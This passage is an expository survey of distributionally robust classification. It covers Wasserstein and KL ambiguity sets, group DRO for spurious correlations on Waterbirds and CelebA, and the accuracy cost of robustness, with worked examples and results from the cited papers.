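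The worst-case and optimistic rules can move the boundary in opposite directions. Suppose classes A and B are Gaussian with means 0 and 3, both with variance 1, and the learner knows B's mean only to within 1. The ordinary boundary is 1.5. The worst-case rule moves it to 1.67, which shrinks the region assigned to B, the uncertain class, while the optimistic rule moves it to 1.

### Why a wrong centre needs a large radius

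The learner can also put the entire fitted model at the centre of a ball. A Gaussian centre covers inputs that the sample lacks, and the learner can estimate it from relatively little data if the Gaussian family is right. Kuhn and colleagues compare this kind of centre with the sample itself. If each of the n sample points has m measurements, the typical Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks like n^(−1/m). With ten measurements, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as much data. Errors in the parameters of a correct Gaussian model shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes only four times as much.

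If the family is wrong, the fitted model stays some distance from the truth however much data the learner has, and a ball around it must have at least that radius to contain the truth. This radius can be harmfully large, as in the earlier example of two stretched classes. Their means were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the learner fitted round Gaussians with a standard deviation of 2.15 in both directions. For Gaussians whose axes line up, the squared type-2 Wasserstein distance is the squared distance between the means plus the squared differences between the standard deviations. The fitted means match the true ones, so each fitted class is √(0.85² + 1.65²) = 1.86 from the true class.

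A ball of this radius around each class also lets the adversary make the classes identical by moving both to the origin, which is only 1.41 from each fitted mean. In the worst case, no classifier does better than guessing, although the Bayes classifier for the true distribution has an error of about 2%. Centring the balls on distributions with a more accurate shape would help far more here than choosing a better radius.

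The problem grows when a class has several clusters. Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, simulated 1,200 points in three equally common clusters centred at (−4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), and fitted a single Gaussian to them. The ball around this Gaussian must have a radius above 2.23 to include the three-cluster distribution. If a linear classifier with weights of length 1 had that much uncertainty about its inputs, the penalty could add up to 2.23 to its logistic loss. Guessing has a logistic loss of only 0.69, so the robust learner would shrink its weights towards zero.

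### Moving the centre or reshaping the set

Several recent methods try to keep the advantages of a model without the large radius. Their experiments cover decision problems such as stocking and scheduling, not classifiers.

Bayesian sets use the posterior, the learner's updated beliefs about the model's parameters, to place the centre. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, point out that a wrong model or a few outliers can pull an ordinary posterior far from the truth. In their example, 20% of the training data are outliers, and the KL divergence from the centre is 0.38 for the true distribution but 0.18 for a misleading one shifted towards the outliers. Any KL ball around that centre that includes the true distribution therefore also includes the misleading one.

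Their alternative changes both the centre and the measure of distance. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen class of smooth functions. The method repeatedly reweights the data at random, each time finding the member of the model family with the smallest MMD from the reweighted data. The average of these fitted members is the centre of an MMD ball. In the outlier example, the truth is now closer than the misleading distribution, at 0.55 against 0.65. The radius must still cover the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the family, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, so a family far from the truth still requires a large radius.

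In one test, a seller chose how much stock to buy from 20 observations of demand, using a model that assumed one peak when the true demand had two. The robust Bayesian set did better than the ordinary Bayesian ones. Compared with the robust set, a plain MMD ball centred on the sample had a slightly lower average cost at most small radii but a higher variance with one product, and a lower average cost and variance with five. When the model was right and the data were clean, the ordinary Bayesian sets did best. The robust set had its clearest advantage with contaminated training data, both in this task and in choosing a portfolio of five assets, but it took more computation. These results favour centring the set on the sample when the data are clean and the model is doubtful.

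Diagnostic transport uses held-out data to correct the errors of a fitted model. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, first compute, for each held-out outcome, the model's probability of that value or a lower one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner estimates their actual distribution in each context and uses it to build a map T from the model's distribution to the true one. For example, if the model's median is 0 and the true median is 0.5, T sends 0 to 0.5. The method applies T to every distribution in the ball, which shifts the centre and changes the transport cost.

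Zhou and colleagues prove that refitting a model from the wrong family leaves a minimum radius however much data is used, whereas the radius of the corrected set can shrink to zero. The proof requires held-out data from the same population as future cases. They simulated four kinds of error in a Gaussian model: a shifted mean, a local rise in variance, a heavy tail and a rare group of very high outcomes. Refitting eventually matched the correction only for the shifted mean. Diagnostic transport gained most with the rare group, where correcting the centre alone was not enough.

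They also tested diagnostic transport on planning for power outages, using records from an Indianapolis utility. The base model used data from 2014 to 2016, and the planner made monthly decisions from January 2017 using only earlier records. For most of the period, diagnostic transport kept the excess cost over perfect information lower and steadier than either the original model or a regularly refitted one. The method currently handles a single continuous outcome, such as the length of an outage. A class label takes only a few values, so its distribution function has jumps. The theory rules these out, so a version for classifiers would need a different map.

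Dey and Mehrotra replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. A mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution, so the centre of the set can be close to the true distribution. Their adversary can move probability between components and change the components' means and covariances. The Bures–Wasserstein distance, which is the type-2 Wasserstein distance between Gaussians used in the stretched-classes example, measures these changes. Dey and Mehrotra compare this adversary with one that can only reweight the fitted components.

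The test was a charging schedule for electric vehicles that had to meet its requirement with a chosen probability. With a target of 95%, the reweighting method reached 92.8% to 94.9% on new data, and it missed every target, even at radii of 5 and 10. When the component means could also move by up to 5% or 10%, the schedule reached 95.0% to 97.7%. Meeting a 99% target required both the 10% range and the largest radius tested for that method, 0.01. The extra protection raised the schedule's cost by 1.5% to 5%, and the computation took 4.6 to 24 hours.

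## Why can a reweighting adversary leave a classifier unchanged, and what do known groups add?

In the clinic example with one blood reading, robust training under a KL set halved the scores but flagged the same patients. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that this is typical of f-divergence sets. When the adversary can reweight the examples freely, robust training tends to have the same target as ERM, which is the best classifier for the assumed distribution. Known groups change this because they restrict what the adversary can reweight.

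### Worst-case error rises with ordinary error

Under the zero-one loss, every error has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction has a loss of 0, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring one error over another. If it gives two errors different weights, replacing both with their average leaves the risk unchanged and does not increase the divergence, because f is convex. The adversary therefore needs only two density ratios, one for all the errors and one for all the correct predictions.

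Let e be the ordinary error and v the worst-case error. The ratios are then v/e and (1 − v)/(1 − e). For a KL set of radius r, the adversary raises v until

v log(v/e) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − e)) = r

This equation depends on the classifier only through e. At a radius of 0.1 and an ordinary error of 5%, the adversary multiplies the weight of each error by about 3.5 and the weight of each correct prediction by 0.87, which raises the error to 17.3%.

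| Ordinary error | Worst-case error, radius 0.1 | Worst-case error, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.3% | 37.8% |
| 10% | 25.7% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 39.5% | 66.1% |

Hu and colleagues prove that for any f-divergence the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 100%. Classifiers therefore rank in the same order under both measures, except that those with a worst-case error of 100% tie. Under CVaR with α = 0.2, for example, the worst-case error is five times the ordinary error, up to a maximum of 100%, so all classifiers with an ordinary error of 20% or more tie. A learner who chooses a setting, such as the strength of a penalty on the weights, by worst-case error will make the same choice as one who uses the ordinary error.

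The result also holds when the learner must choose from a limited set of classifiers, even if the ambiguity set contains a distribution for which a different classifier would be better. For example, if the clinic can only separate low readings from the rest, its best rule at the original site is to flag everyone whose reading is not low, but its best rule in the new town is to flag nobody. The new town's distribution has a KL divergence of 0.34 from the original, so an ambiguity set of radius 0.35 contains it. But at that radius the worst-case error is 67% for the first rule and 74% for flagging nobody, so the learner still chooses the first rule. The worst case for each rule is a population made up mostly of people that rule misclassifies, so the new town does not affect the choice.

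The theorem covers rules that give each input a fixed label. A rule that tosses a coin for every patient has an error of 50% however the adversary weights the patients, which is below both 67% and 74%. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can only reweight examples. In a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case error depends on how far the examples lie from the decision boundary, so the classifier with the lower ordinary error can have the higher worst-case error.

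### Training with a surrogate loss

Training normally minimises a surrogate loss, so Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about such losses. One supposes that the learner knows the assumed distribution exactly and may choose any function as its score. It also requires f to be differentiable and the loss to be symmetric between the classes and classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it over all functions gives the Bayes classifier. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses meet both conditions on the loss. Under these assumptions, robust training gives the Bayes classifier for the assumed distribution on every input to which the adversary gives any weight. On the remaining inputs, the robust problem may have several solutions, one of which agrees with the Bayes classifier there too.

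In the clinic example, suppose the robust classifier flagged patients with middle readings, 40% of whom are ill. Within that group, its loss would be higher on the healthy patients than on the ill ones. Flagging the group is the best response only if the adversary has raised the share of ill patients to at least half, which requires a higher density ratio for the ill patients than for the healthy ones. But the adversary could then increase the risk by moving some weight back to the healthy patients. This would bring the two ratios closer together without raising the divergence, so the original weighting was not the worst case.

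The other theorem covers training on a finite sample with any model that outputs a single score, including a neural network. Every stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero and training can settle, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The slope of that loss is the original slope multiplied by the adversary's weight, which never falls as the loss rises.

For a KL set with λ = 1, the steeper version of the logistic loss is the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. At a margin of −10, the steepness is about 1 for the logistic loss and about 22,000 for the exponential loss, so a single mislabelled record can pull the robust classifier a long way. The steeper loss is still convex and classification-calibrated if the original was, so the target is still the same Bayes classifier.

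For other divergences, this last step requires the adversary to give positive weight to an example with a score of zero. CVaR can break this condition because a score of zero has a logistic loss of 0.69, and if the threshold η is above that, the steeper loss is flat around the decision boundary.

Both theorems allow robust and ordinary training to give different classifiers in practice. When the learner has a limited set of classifiers, such as linear rules, two surrogates can select different members of the set. Robust training may then change the predicted labels, but its derivation does not imply that the error will fall under a shift.

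The theorems also do not undermine robust training for a user who cares about the loss itself. In Hu and colleagues' tests with a KL radius of 0.5, robust training on the "adult" census data cut the worst-case logistic risk from 1.28 to 0.69, while the ordinary risk rose from 0.33 to 0.65. A score of zero for everyone would give 0.69 on both measures, which is what robust training reached on two of the other datasets. It protected the user from confident mistakes, but mostly by making predictions with little or no confidence.

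### Letting only group proportions change

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Their remedy is to have the user sort the training data into groups, and to assume that a shift changes only how common each group is. The distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays fixed. The adversary then picks one density ratio per group, subject to the same limit on the divergence. For a chi-square set with a moderate radius r, the worst-case risk has the form

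ordinary risk + √r × standard deviation of the group risks

where the standard deviation weights each group by its size. Two classifiers with the same ordinary risk can now differ in worst-case risk. Suppose a clinic has two sites with equally many patients. Classifier A has an error of 2% at one site and 18% at the other, while classifier B has 11% at both.

| Measure, radius 0.5 | Classifier A | Classifier B |
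|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 10% | 11% |
| Worst case, any patient may gain weight | 31% | 33% |
| Worst case, only the sites' shares may change | 15.7% | 11% |

B does better only on the last measure. The user has to supply the groups, and Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subtypes of a class such as the three types of flu, or the time and place of data collection. The method does not protect against shifts within a group, and if every example were its own group, it would be the same as the unrestricted method.

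Training takes little more computation than before. At each step the learner computes the worst-case weights from the groups' average losses, just as it does for individual examples.

Hu and colleagues compared this method with ERM and with plain DRO, in which the adversary may reweight individual examples. They used eight datasets, linear models, a radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits into training and test data. In the tests below, the groups are the classes, the ambiguity set uses the KL divergence, and only the class proportions change in the worst case.

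| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Plain DRO | Group-based | Worst-case error: ERM | Plain DRO | Group-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

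The group-based method had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets and about the same on satimage, but its ordinary error was usually higher. Plain DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on every dataset and improved the worst case on only two. Hu and colleagues attribute this to plain DRO's sensitivity to outliers.

They also merged classes in four datasets to test subtypes. On MNIST, for example, the task was to tell odd digits from even, and the ten digits served as the groups. The group-based method again had the lowest worst-case error on all four datasets. With the chi-square divergence, it did slightly worse than ERM on one dataset.

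These tests favour the method in one respect, because Hu and colleagues computed the worst case by reweighting held-out data with the same groups, divergence and radius used in training. The results therefore show that the method protects against the shift its user specified, but not how often users specify the right one.

### Group DRO for neural networks

Group DRO drops the radius and lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. Since the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest risk, the learner minimises

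max over groups g of the average loss in group g

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this to spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in most of the training data but fail in some groups. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting bird photographs onto land and water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Each combination of label and background, or of label and gender, forms a group. Group labels are available during training but not at test time.

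The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by the exponential of a step size times the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.1, a loss of 1.5 raises the weight by 16% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.2 raises it by 2%. The algorithm then updates the network with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version, which trained only on the worst group at each step, was unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, and they proved that it converges for convex losses.

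On its own, this made little difference on CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss in each group falls almost to zero and the adversary can barely raise it by reweighting the groups. Both ERM and group DRO reached about 100% training accuracy in the worst group. They failed only on new images, because the network had memorised the rare examples instead of learning what distinguishes them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or by penalising large network weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images for a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time.

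| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When the network can't fit every training example, ERM has low accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO does not. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO.

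The model still overfit small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 images of waterbirds on land as for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a search over all these settings, group DRO reached worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM.

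### Simpler rivals

A learner can compensate for rare groups by sampling every group with equal probability. Sagawa and colleagues got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA this way, a few points below group DRO. For a convex loss, some fixed group weights always give the same model as group DRO, but the learner cannot know them without solving the robust problem. Such weights may not exist for a neural network.

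Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a wider search in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method, they ran 50 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and batch size, five times each.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
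| Class-balanced batches | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Group-balanced batches | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to under 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA. Most of the change comes from ERM, which did far better here than in the 2019 tests, probably because of the wider search. Group DRO clearly beat balancing only on MultiNLI, a language task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where it scored 78.0% against 69.6% for the best alternative.

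Discarding data works surprisingly well, given that equal groups in Waterbirds leave only 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for margin-maximising linear classifiers. When features have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme points than a small one, and these points push the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, training on the smaller dataset was also about seven times faster than training with group DRO.

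Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the network needs robust training. They trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they tested it on birds against a plain grey background. It had therefore learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background in its final decision. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the network's last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with groups of equal size.

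DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as the 2019 figures for group DRO. It needs group labels only for the held-out set, while group DRO needs them for all the training data. DFR's success depends on the network having learned the right features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

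### When nobody has labelled the groups

Several methods use a network's mistakes to identify likely members of rare groups. Just Train Twice, the best known, trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second network on data in which the first one's errors are repeated many times. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains only the last layer and weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95.

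These weights resemble those of the KL adversary, but they can change the classifier when plain DRO often does not. One difference is that the weights come from a first network and stay fixed, so they don't follow the new classifier's own mistakes. The other is that the methods usually get information about groups through their settings, because researchers pick γ, the number of repetitions or the stopping time by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set with group labels.

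Idrissi and colleagues found that, without group labels in the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 20 points over four benchmarks for Just Train Twice, 16 for ERM and 15 for group DRO. Even with the labels, Just Train Twice was no better than ERM on Waterbirds and four points worse on CelebA, though its CelebA results varied widely between runs. Group labels were therefore more useful for choosing a model than for training it.

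Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both sets from 0.05 to 1 and, for a fair comparison, also gave the ERM baseline the held-out data. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Methods without group labels also work by making the groups more even, either by balancing the classes or by upweighting hard examples. Hill and colleagues conclude that these retraining methods probably can't outperform DFR, which balances the groups explicitly.

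### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks have changed little. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still evaluates a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, with group DRO among its baselines. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so small differences between methods on that dataset mean little.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) drops the assumption that the distribution within each group is fixed, and lets the adversary change it along with the groups' proportions. The experiments changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, while the hierarchical method stayed accurate. It also matched the best methods on the original data. As in the 2018 experiments, the test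 shift resembles the one the method is designed for, but the results do show that a classifier can score well on fixed groups and still lose accuracy when the distribution within a group changes.

Very small groups are a harder problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on image tasks that included medical data. Most tasks had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the misleading feature matched the label in up to 98% of cases, which left as few as eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR.

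The most consistent of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each image just enough to flip the network's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true label has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label, which adds examples to the rare groups. The tests used an unbiased model as the teacher, but in practice it would be a human expert, who would be slower and might make mistakes. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a network that already relied on the misleading feature, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout training, so the comparison may understate what group DRO can do.

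Delzer and Bender identify two obstacles for methods of this kind. First, most need group labels, and an automatic tool that inferred labels from the network's explanations struggled with complex features and very small groups. Second, tuning is difficult when a group has few validation images. With two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to choose a penalty or stopping time reliably.

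## How much accuracy on the assumed model does the protection cost?

Guarding against a wrong data model usually has a cost if the model turns out to be right. The cost is the extra risk of the robust classifier under the assumed distribution P₀:

cost = R(P₀, g_robust) − R(P₀, g_ordinary)

If the ordinary classifier has the lowest risk under P₀ of all the classifiers available to the learner, the robust classifier's risk under P₀ must be at least as high. The difference depends heavily on the radius of the ambiguity set and is often tiny when the radius is small.

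### Why a little protection is cheap

Suppose a classifier has a single parameter θ, and ordinary training sets it to θ₀, where the risk on the assumed model is lowest. The risk has zero slope there, so if robust training moves θ by a small step s, the risk rises by about ½Hs², where H is the curvature of the risk. The spread of the losses determines how much an adversary can add to the risk by reweighting the data. This spread is usually not at its minimum at θ₀, so robust training reduces it in proportion to s. Halving the step therefore halves the protection but cuts the added risk to a quarter.

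In the example of the clinic with one blood reading, the adversary can be limited by a penalty instead of a radius. It may choose any weights, but the penalty is their KL divergence from the assumed distribution, divided by δ, so a larger δ means more protection. Repeating the earlier calculation for any δ gives a robust score of log(p/(1 − p))/(1 + δ) for a group in which a share p is ill, which is half the ordinary score when δ = 1.

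| δ | Mean logistic loss, assumed distribution | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.4645 | 0.314 |
| 0.1 | 0.4658 | 0.263 |
| 0.2 | 0.4689 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.5110 | 0.088 |

At δ = 0.1, the mean loss is 0.3% higher than without the protection, and the variance is 16% lower. Doubling δ multiplies the increase in mean loss by about 3.5 but the reduction in variance by only 1.8. The error rate is 21% in every row because the clinic flags the same patients each time.

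Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved that this holds generally, and that to leading order the mean loss rises with δ² while its variance falls with δ. Their proof requires a loss that is smooth and strictly convex in the parameters, a smooth divergence, a small δ and a large sample. Logistic regression usually meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. Here δ is a penalty weight, not a radius. For a small f-divergence ball of radius r, the matching δ is proportional to √r, so the mean loss rises with r and the variance falls with √r. When the radius is a distance, as in the Gaussian example below, the loss of accuracy on the assumed model grows with the square of the radius.

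One test of the idea refitted logistic regression on 25 random resamples of breast cancer data from 569 patients, using ten measurements, and evaluated each fit on the original records. At δ = 0.2 the average log-likelihood was 1.1% better than that of the ordinary fit, and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4 the average was about the same as for the ordinary fit, and the variance was almost 40% lower. The resampling imitates the error from a limited sample, so the test does not show how the model would do on a different population.

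### How the cost grows with the radius

In the earlier example with 101 features, the mean is 1.5 for feature 1 and 0.3 for each weak feature. A learner who trains with radius ε sets each feature's weight to its mean minus ε, or to zero if ε is larger than the mean.

At ε = 0.15 the weights are 1.35 and 0.15. On the assumed model, the mean score is 1.35 × 1.5 + 100 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 6.525 and the standard deviation is √(1.35² + 100 × 0.15²) = 2.018, so the accuracy is Φ(3.233) = 99.94%. If every feature then shifts by 0.3 in the harmful direction, the mean score falls by 0.3 × 16.35 = 4.905 and the accuracy falls to Φ(0.803) = 78.9%.

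| Training radius | Assumed model | Every feature shifts by 0.3 | Only feature 1 shifts, from 1.5 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 99.96% | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.15 | 99.94% | 78.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 99.87% | 82.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 88.5% | 61.8% |

Raising the radius from 0 to 0.25 increases accuracy under the 0.3 shift by 16 points and lowers accuracy on the assumed model by 0.6 points. Raising it further to 0.3 adds less than two points under the shift and lowers accuracy on the assumed model by another six. At 0.25 the 100 weak features have small weights but together still supply almost half of the mean score. At 0.3 their weights are all zero, and nothing changes between 0.3 and 1.5 because only feature 1 is left.

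Suppose the assumed model and the full 0.3 shift are the only two possibilities. A learner who wants the best average accuracy should prefer radius 0.25 to ordinary training if the probability of the shift is above about 3%, and should prefer 0.3 to 0.25 only if it is above about 78%. The min-max rule gives 0.3 whatever the probability, because it does not depend on probabilities.

In the last column, feature 1 moves by 1.2, which is outside every set in the table. The classifier trained at 0.3 does far worse than the ordinary one, as it did when the instrument for feature 1 failed completely. A classifier trained at 0.15 avoids almost all of this loss and is still right 99.2% of the time.

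Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that for equally common Gaussian classes the loss of accuracy is at most of order ε² when ε is small, and that it shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. In this example their bound applies up to a radius of about 0.18, which excludes the steep part of the curve. At a radius of 0.15 the bound is 0.033 percentage points, and the actual loss is 0.021.

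They also found that protection can reduce accuracy more when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and class means of ±1, and the adversary can shift the means by up to 0.8. With equal classes, the robust and ordinary rules both use the sign of the feature, and both are 84.1% accurate. If 60% of cases belong to class +1, the ordinary rule's threshold moves to −0.20 and its accuracy is 84.6%. The robust rule is designed for class means of ±0.2, where the feature is weak evidence, so it relies far more on the class proportions. Its threshold moves to −1.01, and its accuracy on the assumed model drops to 78.5%.

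The loss of accuracy can also be small on real data. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) used a chi-square set to train digit classifiers on 60,000 images, up to 10% of them typed and the rest handwritten. They did not tell the learner which images were typed. Error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. Error on typed digits generally fell by one to two points, for instance from 2.1% to 0.6% when a tenth of the training images were typed. With no typed images in training, it fell by only 0.6 points, and error on the typed digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

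### When protection costs nothing

If only the distribution of inputs shifts, the best label for each input stays the same, so the Bayes classifier is optimal for every distribution in the ambiguity set. If the learner's set of classifiers contains the Bayes classifier and there is enough data to find it, guarding against such shifts does not reduce accuracy on the assumed model.

This changes when the set of classifiers is too small. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) showed that reweighting the training data to imitate a shifted population does not always help, because the test error also depends on whether the model class is correct. For example, the clinic that may only separate low readings from the rest has a different best rule at the original site than in the new town. If it guards against the worse of the two, it flags nobody, which lowers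 its accuracy at the original site by six points.

The ambiguity set must also keep the distribution of labels within each group fixed. A KL set around the joint distribution lets the adversary change how common the disease is within each group, so the clinic's robust scores in the earlier table differ from the ordinary ones. With zero-one loss, this need not matter, because the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error under any f-divergence.

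Duchi and Namkoong give an example from regression, where the aim is to predict a number. If the linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters make errors above any given size as rare as possible. Reweighting the losses therefore doesn't change which parameters are best, so the robust and ordinary solutions coincide. With a finite sample, though, the robust estimate may be less precise than the ordinary one.

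### Small samples

With a finite sample, the robust classifier can do better on the true distribution than ERM. A classifier fitted to n records varies around the best one from sample to sample, and because the risk curves upwards away from its minimum, this variation adds risk of order 1/n on average. Robust training can reduce the variation, as a penalty on the weights does.

Protection has a small effect on accuracy under the assumed model, and can either raise or lower it. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021; SAA is another name for ERM) showed that a small δ changes the expected risk by cδ/(2n), where the constant c depends on the problem and may have either sign. When robust training raises the risk, planning for the best distribution instead of the worst would lower it, but would also make the result more sensitive to errors in the model.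 Even with the ideal δ, the improvement is only of order 1/n².

The example is a stocking decision based on 30 past observations of demand. Ordinary optimisation earned 189 on average, no robust decision earned more, and a slightly optimistic one earned 193. Resampling identified the better direction, robust or optimistic, only 49% of the time with 15 observations and 88% with 30.

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proved that no robust or penalised method can beat ordinary optimisation on the true distribution in large samples. This result applies to the whole distribution of the extra risk, so robust training does not make bad outcomes less likely either. The theorem assumes a smooth problem, far more data than parameters, and a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It does not cover a learner who expects the distribution to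 change.

Many classifiers have far more parameters than Lam's theorem allows. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds from 12,000 images with 12,000 features each, and counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the five highest scores. Robust training raised overall accuracy from 28% to 38%, and accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that regularisation produced most of the overall gain, although the ordinary classifiers already had a tuned penalty on the weights.

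### The price in data

Robust classifiers can also need more training data. For f-divergences where f(t) grows like tᵏ with k > 1, let k\* = k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong proved that, for bounded losses, the worst-case risk of the fitted classifier exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that shrinks like

n^(−1/max(k\*, 2))

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general. For the chi-square divergence k is 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), so halving the excess takes four times as much data. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and at k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much.

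A small k lets the adversary put a lot of weight on rare events. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one case in 1,000. At k = 1.5 and a radius of 1, in the paper's units, the adversary can multiply the weight of those cases by about 92, which raises the error to 9.2%. But a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases, and then the estimated worst-case error is zero.

These rates apply to the hardest problems. Under additional smoothness conditions, Duchi and Namkoong show that the fitted parameters converge at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) for large samples. A correct parametric model also helps. For Gaussian classes and an adversary who moves the inputs, Dan and colleagues give a method whose excess error shrinks like d/n, where d is the number of features, with the same dependence on n as ordinary discriminant analysis.

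Protection then increases the constant in the excess error, which is roughly proportional to exp(−r²/8), where r is the distance between the classes in standard deviations after the adversary moves them closer. In the 101-feature example, r is 6.7 without an adversary and 2.4 with an adversary limited to 0.3, so this factor rises from 0.004 to 0.49. The robust learner therefore needs many more examples to get equally close to the best possible error, though the formula is too rough to give an exact ratio.

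### Does adversarial training have to lose accuracy?

Neural networks trained on altered images usually do worse on unaltered ones. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable given the data or whether better training could remove it.

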